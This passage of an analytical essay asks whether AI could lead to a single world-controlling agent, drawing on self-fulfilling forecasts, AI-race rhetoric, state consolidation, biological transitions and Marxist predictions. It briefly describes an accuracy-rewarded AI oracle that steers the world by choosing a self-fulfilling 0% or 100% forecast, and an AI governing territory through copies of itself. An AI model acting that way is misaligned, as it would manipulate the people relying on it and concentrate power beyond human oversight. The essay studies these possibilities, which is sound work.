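A consistent forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that its curve has no jumps. On a square graph with p along the bottom and R(p) up the side, both running from 0 to 1, consistent forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Since R(p) is a probability, the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so a continuous curve has to touch the diagonal somewhere. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the 1954 papers used the Brouwer fixed-point theorem, which extends this result to more dimensions.

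### Two ways of reacting to a forecast of consolidation

People might respond to a forecast of consolidation by trying to prevent it. Suppose that when everyone believes the probability of consolidation is p, its actual chance is R(p) = 0.8 − 0.5p. The chance is then 80% if everyone thinks consolidation is impossible and takes no precautions, and 30% if everyone thinks it is certain and resists. The forecast matches the actual chance only when p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.8/1.5, or about 53%.

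They might instead race, because nobody wants to lose a contest with one winner. Suppose R(p) = 3p² − 2p³. A forecast is consistent when R(p) = p, which gives p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the consistent forecasts are 0, 50% and 100%.

| Published forecast | Actual chance if people resist | Actual chance if people race |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 20% | 70% | 10% |
| 40% | 60% | 35% |
| 50% | 55% | 50% |
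| 60% | 50% | 65% |
| 80% | 40% | 90% |
| 100% | 30% | 100% |

If people race when they are told to expect consolidation, a forecast that it is certain will come true. A forecast that it is impossible would also come true in the same world, so neither success would reveal a law. A small error can also grow. If the forecaster publishes 60% and keeps revising the forecast to match the actual chance, it rises to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and 97%. If the forecaster starts at 40%, the forecast falls towards zero in the same way.

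A real law of consolidation would make R flat. Astronomers can publish the date of an eclipse without changing it, and a singleton that would form whatever anyone did would have R(p) = 1 for every p. To find evidence of such a law, people would have to look at what happens when nobody hears or believes the forecast, not only at whether famous forecasts came true.

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) models two kinds of reaction among many small actors. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers" do the same as others. Drivers choosing between two roads are hermits, because each wants the emptier road, while bank depositors are trackers. When hermits learn gradually from their mistakes, the result settles at a level that depends on their incentives, whatever they first expected. When everyone is a tracker, the forecast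 determines the result, but only if people believe it fully. A forecaster who publicly predicts that seven eighths of trackers will cooperate, but knows the announcement will have only half its intended effect, should privately predict seven sixteenths.

His model fits a public of millions better than it fits the contest to build advanced AI, where a few companies and governments can each change the result. These few may also react in both ways, since Bostrom allows for growing support for a singleton as well as resistance to one.

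### When nobody can find a correct forecast

The theorem shows that a consistent forecast exists, but not how to find one. As Palacio-Vera points out, forecasters would need to know the whole of R, including how far people will believe them. Trial and error can also fail. If R(p) = 1 − p, the consistent forecast is 50%, but a forecaster who starts at 80% and keeps correcting to match the result will alternate between 80% and 20% forever. Forecasters also could not use trial and error to predict a permanent singleton, because they could not observe more than one forming.

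Continuity can fail too. Suppose a government will take over every AI laboratory once the published chance of a singleton reaches 50%, and that the takeover would cut the actual chance from 70% to 20%. Every forecast below 50% is too low and every forecast of 50% or more is too high, so no consistent forecast exists. A large electorate may react fairly smoothly to a poll, but a few governments that each make yes-or-no decisions may not. If the government's threshold were random, the actual chance could fall steeply but continuously as the forecast rose, and a consistent forecast would exist again.

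This also explains why the theorem is consistent with the example of the lamp that always does the opposite of what the machine displays. The machine can display only "on" or "off", so R has a jump. If the machine could display a probability p that the lamp will be on, and the wiring switched the lamp on with probability 1 − p, the machine could correctly display 50%.

Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that in most cases of self-defeating public predictions at least one correct prediction exists. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a whole economy under uncertainty and showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. A forecast of who will control AI would use many kinds of data, so nobody can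 assume that a correct one exists.

A widely trusted AI forecaster could also affect the outcome it predicts. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a post about AI systems that people consult as oracles, treats an oracle's belief about the world as a function of its own prediction, and looks for predictions that match the resulting belief. If people race in response to forecasts, there may be several such predictions. An AI rewarded only for accuracy would score better with a matching prediction of 0% or 100% than with one of 50%, because it could be sure of the outcome. It would in effect choose whether a singleton forms, and it would score equally well either way.

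### The AI race as a self-fulfilling forecast

Russian president Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the nation that leads in AI will "become the ruler of the world". *Killer Apps* (2019), from the American security think tank CNAS, reported that this view had become commonplace in the world's capitals. Alvin Graylin describes a similar belief in Washington in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He writes that American strategy reflects a concern that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, will win a permanent advantage. This is a forecast of an absorbing state, but it is a forecast of a singleton only if the advantage is what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes him defining this as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination".

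Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, examined the dangers of both an actual AI race and talking about AI as a race. Either could make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage cooperation. They acknowledged that the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were already competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

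Later writers describe several ways that belief in one permanent winner could help produce one. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that if the winner's monopoly is nearly endless and losing is fatal, each side has a reason to launch an unsafe system before its rival does. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of Stargate, a $500 billion American infrastructure project that its backers justify by the need to stay competitive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies use the race to resist regulation at home and reduce international agreements to toothless statements of principle. In the model of two permanent outcomes, this would lower the chance of a plural settlement.

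The forecast could have these effects even if it were wrong about the technology. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that some analysts expect AI to let one country destroy another's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this, and others think spies would soon erase any lead. But Rendall et al. warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to attack in a crisis.

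The forecast's effect on events so far is harder to judge. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that Americans have misunderstood what China is doing. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore" paths to general AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power. Some Chinese companies want to build AGI, but they invest far less than their American rivals. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on the research behind the article, calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

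If that is right, most of the prophecy has not come true in China after nine years of loud repetition. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Either the Chinese government does not believe the forecast or it does not react as the racing model assumes. The forecast does seem to have had some effect. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the United States published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one person's account, but this kind of reaction would make such a forecast come true.

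American companies are racing one another, and a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes their contest as the race to AGI that actually exists. But they might have raced for profit anyway, so their behaviour does not show how much the forecast of a permanent winner contributed. Measuring that would require comparing companies or governments that believe the forecast with similar ones that do not.

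Fisher and Severini think that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe it is. This is plausible for AGI, since racing to build a technology makes it more likely that somebody succeeds. It is less clear that racing makes a singleton more likely. Two rivals who both believe in a single permanent winner may spend so much on stopping each other that neither can win, and a government that expects to lose has a strong reason to propose a treaty.

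## The record of mergers among states and organisms

Nobody has seen AI developers merge into one agent, so people who expect it often argue from past mergers. Villages combined into states, and single cells evolved into animals, but neither process has ended in a single state or a single organism.

### From half a million villages to 193 states

The American anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated in a 2005 lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, that the number of independent political units in the world peaked at about half a million around 1500 BC. Most were villages with no ruler above them. Villages kept growing and splitting after that, but larger units absorbed them faster than new ones formed, leaving 193 by his count in 2005. In an interview published with the lecture, he called the trend towards a world state "irresistible".

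The early figures are rough guesses, and Carneiro's own estimates varied. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, reports that Carneiro's 1978 estimates started below 200,000 political units around 9000 BC and peaked at 600,000 around 1000 BC. On those numbers, the world became more divided for 8,000 years before the trend reversed. Someone in 1000 BC who extrapolated from those 8,000 years would have predicted more and more independent villages.

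*World State Formation* (Chase-Dunn, 1990) reports that in 1978 Carneiro extrapolated the last 2,000 years of his series and concluded that a world state would almost certainly form within the next millennium, most probably by about 2300. The number of political units fell from half a million to 193 in 3,500 years, an average of about 0.22% a year. At that rate it would not reach one until about 4350. To reach one by 2300, it would have to fall about eight times as fast. By 2005 Carneiro said only that a world state, if it came, would take hundreds of years and maybe thousands.

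The number of states has risen since 1945. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193. Some of the new members were existing countries that joined late, such as Japan and Switzerland, but most had been colonies or parts of larger states such as the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. Mergers have been rare. The two Germanies united in 1990, as did the two Yemens, while Egypt and Syria united in 1958 and separated three years later. Eighty years is short compared with 3,500, so the long-term trend may still hold, but a trend that can reverse for eighty years without being refuted is little use for predicting the next eighty.

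### Weighing states by their size

Carneiro's count gives Tuvalu the same weight as China. The political scientist Rein Taagepera instead used an "effective number" of states, which gives large states more weight. If sᵢ is each state's share of the world's land or people, then

N = 1 / Σ sᵢ².

Four states with shares of 45%, 29%, 21% and 5% have an effective number of 3.0, meaning power is as concentrated as among three equal states. Small states barely affect the result, which helps because historians know little about most small ancient societies.

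Taagepera measured areas on the maps in historical atlases, treating each coloured patch as a state, and estimated populations with the help of an atlas of population history. He then fitted exponential curves to 5,000 years of data, with t as the year AD:

by area, N = 1,300 e^(−0.0019t);

by population, N = 31 e^(−0.0008t).

The area curve fits well (r² = 0.90) and reaches a single state in about the year 3800. The population curve fits less well (r² = 0.68) and reaches one in about 4300. All the measured values for area lie within a factor of ten of the curve, but a factor of ten corresponds to about 1,200 years at this rate of decline, so the projected date could be anywhere from about 2600 to about 5000. Taagepera thought it highly unlikely that a world state would form even briefly before 2600, and warned that "extrapolation is not prediction".

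The area curve cannot be a law, because it gives an effective number of 0.65 states for the year 4000, and an effective number can never be below one. The curve has to fail at some point and, as with the merging developers, we cannot tell from the fit to past data whether several states will still be left when it does.

An earlier paper, *Size and Duration of Empires* (Taagepera, 1978), faced a similar problem with the growth of the largest empires. An exponential curve through their peak sizes between 3000 BC and AD 100 would exceed the Earth's total land area by 2200. Taagepera therefore fitted an S-curve with the Earth's land area, excluding Antarctica, as its ceiling. On this curve, the three largest states together hold 75% of the land by 3000. But he assumed the ceiling rather than finding it in the data, and an S-curve approaches its ceiling without reaching it.

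### How the choice of data moves the endpoint

Other researchers have extrapolated similar records. Taagepera cites Naroll, who studied historical empires, and Marano, who projected the area of the largest empire. *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data* (Peregrine, Ember and Ember, 2004) fitted a quadratic curve to the growth of political integration over 12,000 years. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) returned to the effective number of states.

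| Forecast | What it extrapolates | Date of a single world state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll (1967) | The record of historical empires | 50% chance by 2200 |
| Marano (1973) | Area of the largest empire | 3500 |
| Carneiro (1978) | Number of independent units | About 2300 |
| Taagepera (1997) | Effective number by area | About 3800 |
| Taagepera (1997) | Effective number by population | About 4300 |
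| Peregrine and colleagues (2004) | Political integration in 289 archaeological cases | By 5000 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) | Effective number by area | About 3700 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) | Effective number by population | About 5000 |

The dates differ by up to 2,800 years. Between 1997 and 2024, the date based on area moved a century closer, while the date based on population moved 700 years further away.

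Whether there has been a trend in the last two thousand years also depends on the measure. By population, the effective number of states was about 5 around AD 100, about 5 again after 1800, and 15 in 1995. Taagepera describes this number as essentially stationary since AD 100, so by this measure there has been no lasting consolidation since the Roman Empire. One reason is that China, which often had far more people than any other state, held 37% of humanity in 1800 but only 21% in 1995.

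The starting date matters just as much. A simple way to see this is to take the largest state at two dates, work out its average growth rate between them, and continue at that rate until one state covers all 133 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica. If the areas are A₁ and A₂ at dates t₁ and t₂, the growth rate and the date of a world state are

g = ln(A₂/A₁) / (t₂ − t₁) and T = t₂ + ln(133/A₂) / g.

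The areas below are Taagepera's, in millions of square kilometres.

| Largest state at the start | Largest state at the end | Projected world state |
|---|---|---|
| Persia, 500 BC (5.5) | British Empire, 1925 (35) | About 3670 |
| Persia, 500 BC (5.5) | Russia, 1995 (17.1) | About 6500 |
| Jurchen empire, late 1100s (2.3) | Russia, 1995 (17.1) | About 2800 |
| Mongol Empire, 1309 (24) | Russia, 1995 (17.1) | Never |

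Extrapolating from the Jurchen empire in northern China gives a world state in about 800 years, but extrapolating from the peak of the Mongol Empire, little more than a century later, gives none. Fitting a curve to the whole record, as Taagepera did, is much better than joining two points, but researchers still have to decide when the record begins and what to measure.

Forecasters may also assume that the largest state of their own time will last. Naroll wrote in 1967 that there would always be a state at least as large as the Soviet Union and that he saw no reason to expect it to shrink or break up, but it broke up in 1991. In 1978, Taagepera thought the largest states, especially the Soviet Union, were somewhat more likely to break up than to give way to larger ones. But he added that Russia's growth curve pointed to continuing stability, so even his data gave no clear warning of the breakup.

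Bostrom extrapolates the growth of social units to a singleton but gives no date. Quantitative extrapolations of that trend put a world state centuries or millennia away. Someone who expects AI to produce a singleton within a few decades is therefore predicting a sharp break from the trend and needs a separate reason to expect it, such as a decisive lead.

### Why societies merged and why they came apart

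Carneiro's explanation of how states formed is more useful than his extrapolation. He had lived among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, in an independent village of about 145 people. Their farming produced more per unit of land or labour than that of the Incas, whose empire had about ten million people. Productive farming was therefore not enough to create a state. War was not enough either, because villages fought one another in both Amazonia and Peru.

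Carneiro argued that the difference was whether the losers could escape. In Amazonia, a defeated village could move elsewhere in the forest and farm just as well. On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in narrow river valleys with desert on either side, the sea at one end and mountains at the other. Once a valley was full, the losers had to stay and submit. Villages came under chiefs, and stronger chiefs conquered weaker ones until some valleys had a single king. Carneiro found similar barriers around the Nile, the Indus and the Valley of Mexico.

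The Maya built states without such barriers, so he added that neighbouring villages could also block escape if the land was crowded enough. Adding a condition like this makes a theory harder to refute, but its predictions about where states should have formed early can still be tested. Popper could accept a conditional law of this kind.

Units joined by conquest often broke apart again. Carneiro describes Coosa, a large chiefdom in what is now Georgia, where the paramount chief let the chiefs he had defeated stay in office. By about 1560 one of them had stopped paying tribute and broken away. Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia half a century later, avoided this danger by replacing local chiefs with his brothers, half-brothers and sons.

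Large empires did not become more durable as they grew. Among 78 major states that had run their full course, Taagepera found that the median time spent above half of peak size was 130 years and showed no trend over five millennia. If a world state broke up at the constant rate this implies, it would have about a 0.5% chance of lasting 1,000 years. The real chance could be much higher, because a world state, unlike most empires, would have no outside enemies.

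The nearest thing to a singleton in the past is an empire that had conquered every serious rival within the network of societies it regularly fought or dealt with. According to Chase-Dunn, the political scientist David Wilkinson found about 23 of these "universal empires", which lasted 200 years on average. Wilkinson also found 32 systems of competing states, and the 15 whose length he could estimate lasted about 380 years on average. Chase-Dunn suspects that several of these systems were one or two large empires with smaller neighbours, so the averages may overstate how long independence lasted. But none of the universal empires was permanent, since by Wilkinson's count the world has been in a system of competing states since AD 235.

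Chase-Dunn's main objection to Carneiro is that Carneiro's smooth curve hides the alternation between growth and collapse. Chase-Dunn, Inoue and colleagues (2006), in *Global State Formation*, attribute the long-term growth of states to occasional surges that produced a state larger than any before it. *Comparing World-Systems* counts 22 large increases and 19 large decreases in the size of states, and 59 smaller increases and 58 smaller decreases. States did become larger over the long term, but they shrank almost as often as they grew.

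### What happened when organisms merged

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the standard list of biological transitions in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). It has eight entries:

1. Replicating molecules became enclosed in compartments.
2. Separate genes joined into chromosomes.
3. DNA and proteins took over most of the work that RNA had done.
4. Simple cells gave rise to complex cells with a nucleus.
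5. Sexual reproduction evolved.
6. Single cells gave rise to animals, plants and fungi.
7. Solitary animals formed colonies in which some members do not breed.
8. Primate societies became human societies with language.

Some of these are mergers, but others, such as language, are mainly new ways of storing or passing on information. In 2015 Szathmáry revised the list, treating sex as part of the origin of complex cells and adding the capture of plastids, the structures that carry out photosynthesis in plant cells. The number of transitions therefore depends on how biologists classify them, and the list gives no basis for saying what the next one must be.

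In a 2007 review, Richard Grosberg and Richard Strathmann estimated that multicellular organisms had evolved from single cells at least 25 times. Only about half a dozen of those lineages developed large bodies with many types of cell. Complex cells seem to have arisen only once, or at least only one such lineage has survived.

Most lineages of single cells never became multicellular and have not died out, so joining a larger whole is not the only successful way to live. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that the world's bacteria contain about 35 times as much carbon as all its animals.

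Some transitions have also reversed. Baker's yeast lives mostly as single cells but descends from multicellular fungi. Several lineages of sweat bees went back from living in colonies to nesting alone. A tumour that began in a single dog thousands of years ago still spreads from dog to dog, so cells that were once part of an animal now live as a parasite. Reversal seems much harder once the parts have lost the ability to live alone. Biologists know of no ant species that has returned to solitary life, for example. This somewhat supports the idea that a merger among AI systems could become permanent if it made them similarly dependent on one another.

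### The conditions for a transition

Biologists explain these mergers by asking why a unit would give up reproducing for itself. One answer comes from Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Natural selection favours helping a relative at one's own expense when

rb > c,

where r is how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative and c is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring. Suppose helping costs one offspring and gives the relative 1.5 more. Between genetically identical cells, r is 1, so rb is 1.5 and selection favours helping. Between full siblings, r is usually 0.5, so rb is only 0.75 and selection opposes it. The cells of an animal all descend from one fertilized egg, which makes them almost identical and helps explain why most of them work for the body instead of breeding for themselves.

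Relatedness does not always prevent conflict, so organisms also have ways of suppressing it. Honeybee workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay. Most animals inherit mitochondria, which supply their cells with energy, only from their mothers. This limits competition between different lines of mitochondria in the same cell.

Mitochondria descend from bacteria that were unrelated to the cells they entered. Shared reproduction was the important condition in their case, because once neither partner could leave descendants without the other, each gained from the other's success.

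AI systems could meet some of these conditions. Thousands of copies of one model would be at least as alike as the cells of an animal, and if their goals did not depend on which copy they were, they might have little reason to compete. Models from rival developers are more like the bacterium and its host before they depended on each other. Each company can train and copy its own model without the others, so the models do not reproduce together. Anyone forecasting a merger would have to explain what would make these models depend on one another.

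### Why no transition has left one individual

Each biological transition, such as the origin of animals, produced a new population of competitors. A single agent with no offspring or rivals would therefore not be another such transition.

Competition between the new units also helped hold them together. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* discusses this idea in human societies and quotes the biologists D. S. Wilson and E. O. Wilson: "Selfishness beats altruism within groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups." The second effect requires at least two groups. If one group absorbed all the others, no rival could beat it if it became selfish, but its members could still gain by cheating one another. A singleton would have to prevent this by design or by policing. A powerful AI might manage that, but neither states nor organisms provide an example of a whole that stayed together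 indefinitely without competitors.

The biological record is biased, because humans would probably not have evolved if a single organism had ever taken over all life on Earth. The absence of such a takeover from our past is therefore weaker evidence that takeovers are impossible than it first appears.

Some biologists have begun to apply the theory to people and machines. Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) considers whether people and AI systems might become so dependent on each other that natural selection acts on the combination. Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood's *Cultural inheritance is driving a transition in human evolution* (2025) argues that culture is overtaking genes as the main influence on human evolution, and that this may be making groups more important than individuals. Both ideas are speculative, and neither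 implies a singleton. If people and machines did form combined individuals, there could be billions of them, and human groups that became more like organisms could still compete with each other.

### Whether global communication changes the pattern

A defender of consolidation can reply that distance kept earlier mergers from ending in a single unit. Taagepera estimated in 1978 that a mounted messenger without relays could cover at most 100 kilometres a day. The largest empires before 700 BC had a radius of about 650 kilometres, or roughly a week's ride. The Persians then built a much larger empire by using relay stations and giving governors power that the king could take back. Telegraphs and radio later cut the time to send a message around the world from months to hours, and aircraft cut travel times almost as much.

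Carneiro's theory strengthens this reply. If states form where the losers of wars cannot escape, the whole Earth now resembles one of his Peruvian valleys, because no empty land is left to flee to. On this view, past mergers were local because the barriers to escape were local, and the next round could be global.

This is a good reason not to treat the local limits of past mergers as permanent. But if distance had been the only obstacle, the telegraph should have led to a world state long ago. Fast communication helps an empire give orders, but it also helps people in its colonies organize against it. The effective number of states by area fell to a record low of 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest, but rose to 24 by 1995, even though communication had kept improving.

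Taagepera points out that many record-breaking empires grew by claiming thinly populated desert, steppe or tundra. States have now divided up nearly all such land, so a state can set a new size record only by acquiring another state's land, through conquest or agreement. Nuclear weapons have also made conquest far more dangerous for the attacker, at least when the victim has them.

AI might remove an obstacle that the telegraph did not, the difficulty of trusting subordinates. Powhatan relied on his relatives, but even brothers have separate ambitions. An AI could fill every office with copies of itself, and if they kept the same goals, it could govern a territory of any size without the rebellions that broke up Coosa and many empires. But the copies' goals might diverge as they received different information and instructions. Even if they did not, a rival AI could use the same method, which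 could leave two cohesive agents facing each other, much as two animals can fight even though the cells within each cooperate.

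## How Marxist forecasts of inevitability guided parties and failed

Marxists organized mass parties, and later states, around a theory of where history was going. As part of that theory, they predicted that competition would leave the world's factories, mines and banks with fewer and fewer owners.

### One owner as the limit

In *The General Law of Capitalist Accumulation*, a chapter of the first volume of *Capital*, Marx distinguishes two ways businesses grow. If a country has ten mills worth £100 each, and every owner reinvests profits until each mill is worth £200, there are still ten owners. Marx called this concentration, and it can happen only as fast as the country's total wealth grows. If one owner instead buys out the other nine, the result is one business worth £1,000, although the country is no richer. Marx called this centralisation, and he thought it could happen very fast.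 He wrote that the world would still have no railways if it had waited for individual capitalists to save enough, whereas companies that pooled many people's money built them "in the twinkling of an eye".

Marx gave two main causes for the centralisation of capital. Larger firms produce more cheaply, so they undersell smaller ones and ruin them. Credit then lets the survivors raise other people's money and buy up what is left. In a given society, centralisation would reach its limit only when all capital belonged to "a single capitalist or a single capitalist company". In a footnote of 1890, his collaborator Friedrich Engels added that English and American trusts were already trying to reach this limit within single industries.

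Marx did not predict that a single capitalist or company would come to own all of a society's capital. He mentioned forces that work against this: rich families divide their property among heirs, parts of old businesses split off as new ones, and small firms crowd into industries that large ones have not yet taken over. He also expected workers to revolt first. *Capital Volume One* describes how misery would grow as the capitalist magnates became fewer, and how the workers, whom large-scale production had trained and organized, would take the means of production from them. Marx claimed that this change, which he thought would lead to socialism, would happen "with the inexorability of a law of Nature".

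Karl Kautsky was the leading interpreter of Marx before the First World War. The economist Ludwig von Mises, in *The Marxian Theory of Concentration*, quotes him as writing that capitalist production in the end makes the whole world economy the property of one person or company.

In *Finance Capital*, Rudolf Hilferding (1910) explained how such a merger might spread. If the iron mines form a cartel, a group of firms that fix prices together, they can raise the price of ore. A smelter that sells its iron for 100 might then see its costs rise from 80 to 90, which would halve its profit. The smelters can escape by buying mines or by forming their own cartel and charging more for iron. The firms that buy the iron then have the same reason to combine. Hilferding saw "no absolute limits" to this process. Its ultimate outcome would be a general cartel, one body that decided how much every industry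 produced and had no need for money.

But five chapters later Hilferding called the general cartel "economically conceivable" but socially and politically impossible, because the conflicts of interest within it would destroy it. He also knew that when a cartel holds prices up in a slump, outsiders with lower costs can undersell it. The American steel trust cut production to a minimum in 1907–08 to protect its prices, and the iron market collapsed a year later.

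In *Ultra-imperialism*, Kautsky (1914) extended the argument from firms to states. He thought industrial countries had to keep expanding their trade with agricultural ones, but did not necessarily need rival empires to do so, since they had once relied on free trade. He also thought the arms race was becoming too expensive for capitalists themselves. The price of German 3% government bonds had fallen from 89 in 1905 to 77 in mid-1914, raising the return investors demanded from about 3.4% to 3.9%. The strongest powers might therefore form a federation and give up the arms race, just as competing firms had formed cartels.

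Kautsky finished most of the article several weeks before the war, and it came out on 11 September 1914, six weeks into the fighting. New Left Review's introduction to a translation describes him as confidently predicting that the war was impossible in the very weeks when it broke out. His own wording is much more cautious. He called ultra-imperialism "not impossible" from a purely economic standpoint, and in a passage about the war he allowed that a peace might be only a short armistice.

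Lenin attacked even this cautious version. In *Preface to N. Bukharin's Pamphlet, Imperialism and the World Economy* (Lenin, 1927), written in December 1915, he accepted that the trend was towards "a single world trust" that would absorb every enterprise and every state. But he held that the conflicts along the way would destroy capitalism long before the trust was complete. Lenin thus distinguished a trend from its endpoint as clearly as Popper did later, but he then claimed that a different endpoint was inevitable.

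### A party that waited

The German Social Democratic Party (SPD) was the largest socialist party in the world before 1914. The programme it adopted at its Erfurt congress in 1891 begins with a forecast that Kautsky drafted. According to the SPD's *Erfurt Program*, economic development "invariably" ruins small businesses. An older translation, the SPD's *Erfurt Programme of the Social Democratic Party of Germany*, has "by a necessity of nature", which is closer to the German. The party expected small owners to sink into the working class, society to divide into two hostile camps, and economic crises to become increasingly destructive.

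The rest of the programme lists practical demands, including votes for women, an eight-hour day, a graduated income tax and free medical care. A party could want all of these without believing the forecast, and the programme does not explain how winning them would bring about socialism.

August Bebel, the party's leader, told the same congress that bourgeois society was working so hard at its own destruction that socialists need only wait to pick up the power falling from its hands. He thought nearly everyone in the hall would live to see it. In *The Road to Power* (1909), Kautsky reprinted his 1893 statement that the SPD was "a revolutionary party, but not a revolution-making party". He argued that socialists could no more create the revolution than their opponents could prevent it, so their work did not include instigating it or preparing the way for it.

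This is good evidence that belief in inevitability was a motive, because Kautsky used it at the time to argue for what the party should do. But in the same chapter he also argued that an uprising would almost certainly fail, because modern armies had become so much stronger than civilians, and that the government would welcome one as an excuse to crush the party. He could point to the two attempts on the Kaiser's life in 1878, which had helped Bismarck ban socialist organizations, and to the Chicago bomb of 1886, which had wrecked the American movement for an eight-hour day. Someone who thought socialism was possible but not inevitable could have recommended patience for the same reason.

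The historian Dieter Groh later called the SPD's policy "revolutionary attentism", from the French word for waiting. Marxist Left Review's *Kautsky* attributes the policy to Kautsky's belief in a single line of development, in which workers would become the majority, the majority would win parliament, and it was "just a matter of time" before the workers became socialists. The article quotes Marek Waldenberg, who judged that neither Bebel nor Kautsky had a clear idea of what the party should do during the struggle for power itself.

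The German monarchy collapsed in November 1918, and the SPD found itself in government. It set up a commission under Kautsky to study which industries to nationalize. The commission recommended starting with coal, but the government did not do it. Decades of waiting for the revolution they had forecast may explain why nobody in the party had a plan, but they explain less well what its leaders did in office. By then the leaders also feared civil war, hunger and a Bolshevik takeover, and many of them had long cared more about reform than revolution.

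Russian Marxists drew the opposite lesson from the same book. International Socialism's *What can we learn from Kautsky today?* reports the historian Lars Lih's argument that *The Road to Power* informed the Bolsheviks' strategy and was essential to their victory in October 1917. If he is right, people who believe an outcome is inevitable may either wait for it or try to hasten it, depending on what else they believe.

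### Bernstein's figures and Luxemburg's reply

Eduard Bernstein, who had helped write the practical half of the Erfurt Programme, checked its theoretical half against official statistics in *The Preconditions of Socialism* (1899). Marx had expected the number of capitalists to keep falling. Bernstein found that 44,407 people in Prussia, out of 16.3 million, had incomes above 3,000 marks in 1854. By 1897–98, the population had roughly doubled to about 33 million, while the number of people with such incomes had grown nearly eightfold to 347,328.

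He also found that between the German censuses of 1882 and 1895, the number of people working in businesses with up to five workers rose by about 24%, while the population rose by 13.5%. Larger businesses grew faster, so Marx was right that business was shifting toward them, but the small ones were not disappearing. A giant firm could also have many owners. One English trust that made sewing thread had 12,300 investors.

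These figures are strong evidence against the claim that only a handful of owners would remain, but they do not show that society was becoming more equal. The threshold stayed at 3,000 marks while incomes generally rose, so more people would have crossed it even if everyone's share of total income had not changed. In 1897–98, still only about 1% of the population was above it.

Rosa Luxemburg replied to Bernstein in *Social Reform or Revolution* (1899). She argued that large industry periodically destroys small firms, which then reappear in new branches of production and are destroyed again, so counting them at any one moment would miss the process. She also thought Bernstein had misunderstood the thread trust. Thousands of people might own shares in it, but it was still one enterprise that employed wage workers and followed one policy.

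The first reply could make the theory irrefutable, because both a fall and a rise in the number of small firms would fit it. Luxemburg avoided this by naming two signs of the trend. The minimum capital needed to do business in established industries should keep rising, and large firms should take over new industries from small ones more and more quickly. Researchers could measure both signs in AI as well as in cotton, and both are better tests of consolidation than a count of firms.

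Luxemburg also saw that if Bernstein was right and capitalism was not heading for collapse, the party could no longer claim that socialism was an objective necessity, only that people might want it. Bernstein was content with that. He thought socialists should argue for socialism because it was just, and he stressed political rights and education, without which he thought workers might revolt but would never build a socialist movement.

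The German Social Democratic Party kept the Marxist forecast. At Dresden in 1903, its congress voted 288 to 11 to condemn Bernstein's approach, while its officials continued to work for reforms. Ignaz Auer, the party's secretary, had told Bernstein privately that one doesn't formally decide to do such a thing or talk about it, but simply does it. The doctrine seems to have done little to motivate Auer, at least.

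### The German Communists from 1928 to 1933

In the summer of 1928 the Communist International, the Moscow-led federation of the world's Communist parties, announced that capitalism was entering its "third period" since the First World War, in which its recovery would end and a new wave of revolutions would follow. The German Communist Party (KPD) concluded that the Social Democrats (SPD) were the main obstacle because they kept workers loyal to a dying system, and called them "social fascists".

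The first half of the forecast came true. The Wall Street crash came a year later, and by 1932 about six million Germans were registered as unemployed. The table shows each party's share of the vote in the German parliamentary elections.

| Election | SPD | KPD | SPD and KPD together | Nazis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 29.8% | 10.6% | 40.4% | 2.6% |
| September 1930 | 24.5% | 13.1% | 37.6% | 18.3% |
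| July 1932 | 21.6% | 14.3% | 35.9% | 37.3% |
| November 1932 | 20.4% | 16.9% | 37.3% | 33.1% |
| March 1933 | 18.3% | 12.3% | 30.6% | 43.9% |

A Communist who expected revolution could read the first four rows as confirmation, because the KPD grew and the SPD shrank at every election. In August 1931 the KPD joined the Nazis in backing a referendum to bring down the SPD-led government of Prussia. That October one of its leaders, Hermann Remmele, told parliament that the Communists were not afraid of the fascists, who would ruin themselves faster than any other government, after which the workers would unite and sweep everything away. He said this fifteen months before Hitler took office, so it is evidence of a motive.

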